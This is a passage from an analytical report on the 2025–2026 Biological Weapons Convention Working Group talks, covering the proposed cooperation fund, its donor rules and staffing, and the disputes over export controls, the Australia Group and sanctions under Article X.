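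The chair's draft justifies cost-sharing as a way to strengthen national ownership and donors' confidence. A government that helps pay for a laboratory is probably more likely to maintain it. But the states with the weakest laboratories may find even a small payment difficult. The draft would also allow the Steering Group to consider both cost-sharing and a state's "financial commitment to the Convention" when choosing projects, so a poor country with unpaid bills could be at a disadvantage on both criteria. India consulted other delegations on a compromise in February 2026, and they provisionally adopted the paragraph.

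### What donors may give, and what they get for it

The chair's draft let the fund accept money from UN agencies, regional organisations, foundations, universities, charities and companies as well as from parties. The United States objected to donors other than parties. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that money from non-state sources could bring outside pressure and that funding from "multi-billion dollar corporations" would create conflicts of interest.

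The argument is much stronger against companies than against the EU, whose member states are all parties to the Convention. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to donate separately if the EU could not contribute. Ireland and Australia wanted a broad pool of donors, as did developing countries including the Philippines, Gambia, Pakistan and Colombia. Panama's delegate noted that the parties had already agreed on a paragraph inviting pledges from "other donors".

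Several delegations also pointed out that, as a safeguard, the fund could take money from such a donor only after a written procedure in which any party can object. The United States could therefore already block a donation from a company it distrusted. Any other party could also block one from the EU, so the safeguard is something of a risk for the fund as well.

Donors may also want to see how the Steering Group spends their money. The October draft let states, UN agencies and intergovernmental organisations attend the group's meetings as observers, and speak, if they gave at least 10 per cent of the fund's target. The threshold for foundations, universities, charities and companies was 20 per cent. Supporters thought donors would otherwise lack the confidence to give, while opponents thought this gave funders too much influence. Meyer summed up the problem as "I pay, I go", and asked why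 someone in the Amazon with a useful idea but no money should have less access than a donor.

By August 2026 delegates were considering texts without the thresholds. One text would let every party outside the Steering Group attend and speak. Samoa liked this, because small states have neither the money to be major donors nor the staff to be full members, but might want to speak about projects they had submitted. Russia, South Korea and Australia objected that the parties already had the Advisory Group for such discussions. Sweden had favoured the thresholds as an incentive for donors, but preferred a small, closed group to one that everyone could join.

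France then offered to let observers submit written comments without speaking, and Australia said it could accept that. India suggested that non-state donors take part in the Advisory Group instead, where they could explain their interests without being present while a small group divided up the money. This looks like the best of the proposals, though it does less for Samoa. South Africa reported at the end of the session that delegates had reached no consensus on either the fund or the Steering Group.

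### Would there be any new money?

In August 2025, the support unit issued separate cost estimates for the two mechanisms and related measures. Estimates of meeting and staff costs cannot show how much help laboratories would receive, because under the draft the Review Conference would set the fund's target and donors would decide how much to contribute.

Staffing is another reason for caution. The October draft would expand the support unit from four people to seven, to handle both mechanisms and other new work. Its science section calls for three new staff dedicated to the science mechanism. If these are the same three posts, the cooperation mechanism would get no new staff of its own, even though the unit would have to advise applicants, check for duplicate projects, administer the fund and monitor results. In February 2026 delegates agreed on the staffing paragraph but left the numbers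 blank.

The Article X database is a cooperation scheme with no money to fund requests that no donor takes up. The October draft would have used assessed contributions to pay for a single portal combining this database with others. The text proposed in February would use voluntary contributions to set up the portal and assessed contributions only to run it. Delegates provisionally adopted a revised version later that week.

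A donor could also move money into the new fund from a programme it already runs. Australia, for example, reports its health security work in the Indo-Pacific as cooperation under Article X. The rule against duplicate projects would stop the fund from paying twice for the same training, but it would not stop a government from cutting one programme to pay for another. Such a cut would also be hard to notice. The Review Conferences of 2011 and 2016 encouraged parties to report regularly on their cooperation, but a support unit official told the August session that very few had done so.

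The fund would probably start small and take some of its money from existing aid. Developing countries could still gain from it, because recipients would have seats on the Steering Group that chose the projects. At present, a donor running its own programme decides what to offer and to whom.

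## Export controls and sanctions

Even if a cooperation fund paid for a laboratory's fermenter, the manufacturer's government could block the sale by refusing an export licence. Economic sanctions can also block it. The parties have argued about licence refusals and sanctions for decades. In CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026), Guthrie calls this probably the most challenging issue before the Working Group and observes that no text on it has ever pleased everyone.

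### A refused fermenter

In a hypothetical example, a public vaccine laboratory in a developing country orders a 100-litre fermenter from a European manufacturer. The manufacturer's government requires a licence to export fermenters of 20 litres or more, so the company applies for one. Officials check who the buyer is, what it plans to grow and who else could use the tank. They find that the laboratory shares its site with a military research institute. They have no evidence of a weapons programme, but they can't rule one out, and they refuse the licence. Because some of their information comes from an intelligence service, they don't tell the laboratory why.

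The laboratory's government accuses the exporting state of violating Article X by refusing to export the tank. It argues that the tank is for making vaccine and that its scientists have a right to take part in peaceful exchange. The exporting state replies that Article III forbids it to help anyone make a biological weapon, that Article IV requires it to enforce the ban at home, and that Article X promises only the fullest "possible" exchange. Both arguments are consistent with the treaty's text, which sets no standard for how much suspicion justifies a refusal and creates no body to apply one.

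In practice, the exporting state decides whether to issue the licence. The company may be able to appeal under that state's own law. The laboratory's government can complain at a Convention meeting or ask for talks under Article V, which obliges the parties to consult about problems in applying the treaty. Under Article VI, it could also complain to the UN Security Council that the exporting state was in breach. *BWC Article X* (2025), a Johns Hopkins interview study, reports that Russia made the first Article VI complaint in 2022, about alleged weapons work in Ukraine rather than a refused export. None of these routes gives anyone the power to order the exporting state to issue the licence.

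If the laboratory were in a country under sanctions, it might be unable to buy the fermenter even if no official blocked the sale. Sanctions typically exempt goods for health and humanitarian purposes, so the government might be willing to license the sale. But the manufacturer may not think one order is worth the paperwork, or may worry about offending the government of a country where it does much more business. Several people interviewed for the Johns Hopkins study, some of them from donor countries, acknowledged that this happens. They said their governments cannot compel private companies to sell.

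### The Australia Group

The fermenter needed a licence because the European government belongs to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting states, chaired by Australia. The group first met in 1985, after UN investigators had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients and equipment for these weapons from Western companies through ordinary trade. Iran is now one of the group's main critics.

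Members agree on common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that require an export licence. Each government decides applications under its own law, but a member that refuses a sale tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. A single refusal can therefore make it hard for our laboratory to buy the tank from another member's companies.

The Australia Group includes the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. China, Russia and Iran are not members. Mexico, which coordinates with the non-aligned group at Convention meetings, is a member. India joined in January 2018 as the 43rd participant.

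Critics call the Australia Group a discriminatory club whose members set rules for countries that have no say in them. They also object to its secrecy. The Johns Hopkins researchers, who interviewed 48 people between June 2024 and January 2025, were told that buyers who don't know why they were refused can neither contest the decision nor address the exporter's concerns. One non-aligned delegation said that properly run controls should not hinder legitimate work, but that a government could easily manipulate them to do so. An independent expert said that almost any refusal can be justified by the same risks that make the controls necessary.

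The group's defenders reply that its members apply the same policies to everyone they trade with, and that a common standard lets buyers know in advance what they will have to show. Several interviewees, including some from the non-aligned group, thought that controls make cooperation easier because they reassure sellers. These are good arguments for having a published list, but they don't address the complaint about secrecy, because a laboratory can know which fermenters need a licence and still not know why it was refused one.

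Members also say that refusals are rare. Several interviewees cited data showing very few refusals connected with sanctions, but *BWC Article X* gives no figures. Donor delegations called the complaints exaggerated, while one independent expert described significant barriers to obtaining equipment for medical research, including vaccine development. These accounts could both be true, because official figures leave out sales that companies abandoned before applying for a licence. A low number of refusals therefore doesn't prove that little harm is done. To find out, researchers would have to ask laboratories in the affected countries what they had tried to buy.

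### Lifting sanctions

Sanctions, licence refusals and supplier groups such as the Australia Group involve different legal arguments, and a government could concede on any one of them without conceding on the others. Delegates nevertheless often discuss them as a single problem.

Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have complained the most about sanctions, particularly American ones. In a December 2025 statement, Iran called sanctions "clearly incompatible" with Article X and said the states imposing them must remove them without delay. It also wanted the cooperation mechanism to have the power to identify and address sanctions.

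Part of Article X requires the parties to avoid hampering one another's development, but only in how they implement the Convention. That covers a government that refuses to export a fermenter because of Article III, but not one that restricts trade with Iran because of its nuclear programme, so this part of the article does little for Iran. Iran has a better argument in the promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange, which contains no exception for unrelated disputes. A state whose sanctions keep vaccine equipment from a laboratory may not be keeping that promise.

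But the promise covers only peaceful biology, while sanctions may also cover oil, banking and other sectors. Iran has a fair case under the treaty for medical exemptions that work in practice, but a much weaker one for lifting sanctions altogether. CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025) describes how delegations have taken opposite views on the question at past meetings. No Review Conference has endorsed Iran's position.

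One Western delegation told the Johns Hopkins researchers that most parties would be willing to deal with practical barriers, although it was unclear how. Governments could, for example, give sellers written assurance that a particular medical sale is lawful. That would help some laboratories without requiring anyone to concede that sanctions violate the treaty.

### Reviewing refusals

The demand for a way to contest refusals goes back to the protocol talks of the 1990s. Negotiators took Article X seriously enough to give it its own facilitator, Ambassador Jorge Berguño of Chile (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). Non-aligned states wanted their proposed Cooperation Committee to monitor how parties carried out the article. Some delegations also wanted a body that could rule on refused transfers, and others wanted to bring export controls into the Convention.

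China and several other states went further in 1994 and called for the removal of all restrictions on transfers between parties. Delegates also debated whether export controls would still be needed once the Convention had a verification system. Arguably they would not, since an exporting government would have less need to guess what a laboratory was doing if inspectors could visit it. But most delegations agreed that controls helped to prevent proliferation, and the parties had not settled the matter when the talks collapsed. *BWC Article X* suggests that the dispute may have held up other parts of the protocol too.

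The treaty neither requires the parties to set up a review body nor prevents them from doing so. Western states object that Articles III and IV put the responsibility on each government, and that a body working by consensus could weaken controls. If an international committee overruled a state's refusal to export a fermenter, and someone then used the fermenter to grow anthrax for a weapon, the state would have supplied it against its own judgement. This seems to me the best argument for leaving the final decision with the exporting state.

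An exporter can still give reasons for a refusal and hear a reply. The laboratory might offer to move the tank to a civilian site or allow visits, and the exporter could then reconsider without giving up its right to refuse. Governments might still withhold intelligence, but they could often say what kind of safeguard would change their minds.

Both sides can find support in past Review Conference declarations, which do not amend the treaty but help show how the parties understand it. According to a United Nations document from the 2011 conference, parties "should not use the provisions" of Article III to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the Convention. The 2011 declaration also called for effective national export controls. The parties later made export controls a topic of their expert meetings from 2018 to 2020, as another United Nations document records.

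The sentence about Article III would help our laboratory if everyone accepted that its tank was for making vaccine. But the exporting government doubts this, and the conferences never agreed on who should settle such doubts.

Most of the recent proposals for the cooperation mechanism have shifted from ruling on refused transfers to arranging practical help. In an earlier statement, Iran promoted a Cooperation Committee and said that states should avoid transfer restrictions that hinder development.

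### Disbanding supplier groups

China has taken its case against restrictions to the UN General Assembly. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security", and in December 2022 another with the same title. Most Western states voted against both. The resolutions urge governments not to maintain restrictions on peaceful transfers that are incompatible with their treaty obligations. They are not binding and do not specify which restrictions are incompatible.

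The treaty offers little support for an order to disband the Australia Group. It does not mention supplier groups, and if one government may lawfully refuse an export licence, it is hard to see why several could not lawfully work from the same list. The strongest complaint would be that a member had followed another's refusal without looking at the evidence, but that is an objection to a particular decision rather than to the group itself.

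Our laboratory would still need licences if the group disbanded. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to establish domestic controls over materials related to biological weapons. Japan reminded the Working Group of this obligation in *Related activities and programmes conducted by relevant International Organizations and entities* (2023). The laboratory would have to apply to each exporting government, possibly under many different control lists.

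Some delegations would prefer an export control system within the Convention, open to every party. A non-aligned delegation told the Johns Hopkins researchers that wider membership would make the rules more transparent. It would also give states that now feel excluded a vote on the rules. But under a consensus rule, any party could block an addition to the control list, including a party that wanted to buy the item for a weapon.

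India belongs to both the Australia Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, so the dispute over export controls is not simply between Western and non-aligned states. India spent decades under foreign technology restrictions because of its nuclear programme, and now applies the Australia Group's controls to its own exports. It has called the cooperation mechanism the "core" of its efforts on assistance under the Convention. Its membership shows that the group will admit a non-aligned state, though a country with little biotechnology to export has less chance of joining. Because India was on both sides of the dispute, it was a natural choice to look for a compromise in 2026.

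### The August 2026 talks

The chair's October 2025 draft, circulated by the BWC Working Group, had five paragraphs of general measures on cooperation, including networks for laboratories and for biosecurity education. None dealt with sanctions or restrictions on transfers. By August 2026 the draft had several disputed paragraphs on these subjects. India's delegate said the text he had been given to work on came from a single delegation and that others had not yet discussed it properly.

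On 18 August Meyer put sanctions on his list of subjects to keep out of the plenary and asked India to consult on them. He also asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for new text on transfer controls, because the plenary debate had given little idea where agreement might lie, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The next day he divided the disputed paragraphs into clusters, which he listed at the United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. India and Norway took on the cluster covering sanctions and the paragraphs on transfers.

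After three small-group meetings, India presented a text on 20 August that drew on past Review Conference declarations and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. According to a machine transcript (United Nations, 2026), India's delegate said the text was meant to reflect some states' concern about obstacles while respecting others' insistence on national sovereignty. Cuba's delegate said that the debate had concentrated on sanctions, but that the text allowed all developing countries to raise the obstacles they faced.

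One sub-paragraph urged the parties not to hamper economic development and peaceful cooperation when they implement the Convention. Cuba asked to replace "purposes not prohibited under this Convention" with "peaceful purposes", the phrase in Article X. Meyer worried that states might disagree about which purposes were peaceful, but nobody else objected and the change went through.

Sub-paragraph (b) called on the parties to ensure that their national rules on transfers were consistent with the objectives and provisions of the Convention. Russia suggested shortening this to "consistent with the Convention". The United States agreed, but also proposed adding a sub-paragraph (c) to note that national controls on transfers were important for preventing the spread of biological weapons.

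Meyer declared (b) agreed, and China immediately objected. Citing the American proposal, its delegate wanted (b) to mention Article X. Iran supported China and asked to add a reference to export control regimes. India then suggested mentioning both the Convention and Article X, which led to the argument over "including inter alia Article X" on the session's last day.

That argument only partly divided rich countries from poor ones. Uganda's delegate said that foreign help during an outbreak might come under Article VII, and that the rules on transfers should cover such help too. Tunisia thought Article III was also relevant. Côte d'Ivoire wanted to return to the facilitators' original text, and on 21 August Mali supported a plain reference to the Convention. China and Belarus joined Cuba in siding with Iran.

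The same day, the parties agreed on an opening paragraph recalling earlier Review Conferences' understandings on restrictions and limitations on transfers. They also confirmed the sub-paragraph on economic development but left sub-paragraph (b) unresolved. India told the plenary that everyone in the small group could accept the mention of Article X, but that the group had not agreed on the wording on export controls. In the plenary, however, the United States, France, Germany and Japan preferred to leave Article X out.

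The United States then offered to accept the mention if a new sub-paragraph encouraged assistance under Article X to support all the treaty's articles, including Article III. Cuba's delegate said this would open "a Pandora's box", and China's said the two articles were not directly related. Iran responded by proposing the 2011 sentence against using Article III to restrict legitimate transfers. South Africa suggested agreeing on the undisputed words and leaving the rest for later, but Iran refused, according to the United Nations transcript.

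### Why old language settled only part of the dispute

The opening paragraph was easier to accept because it recalls earlier understandings without requiring states to choose among them. Iran can cite the sentence about Article III, and the United States can cite the call for effective export controls, so neither had to give up its interpretation.

Sub-paragraph (b) also repeated old language. India's delegate said that the conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 had agreed on it, but did not name a particular article. Those conferences' declarations went through the treaty article by article, so the parties' views on Article III appeared elsewhere in the same document. In 2026, the sentence was in a section on cooperation. The United States tried to add a reminder of non-proliferation beside it, while China and Iran tried to strengthen the link to cooperation.

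Mentioning Article X would change very little legally. France's delegate could not see how national rules could be consistent with the whole Convention but not with one of its articles. Iran's wording on export controls matters more, because it would name licensing systems as something governments must check against the treaty. Critics of the Australia Group could then cite the sentence in their complaints.

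The cooperation mechanism's Advisory Group might also give them a new place to make those complaints. Under the text from India and Norway, it would discuss opportunities and obstacles, hear about national experiences and produce a factual report. In the small group that worked on the text, the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany were on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China were on the other. On the last afternoon, the United States wanted the text to say that the Advisory Group "may" produce a report, while Iran wanted "will", according to the United Nations transcript. The facilitators' text had "should", and delegates left all three options open.

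They also disagreed about whether to say "obstacles" or "challenges". Australia preferred "challenges", which need not be anyone's fault. Cuba would accept adding "challenges" but wanted to keep "obstacles", which more easily implies that some government is responsible. The wording would matter more in a report from the Advisory Group than in a declaration every five years, since the report could become a regular record of complaints about particular countries.

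India's delegate also thought that delegations did not want to make concessions on transfers before they knew what they would get elsewhere in the report, and that better drafting could not solve this.

In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, still described transfer controls as deeply contested. A Brussels Times report on the opening of the final session on 7 December mentioned no agreement on them.
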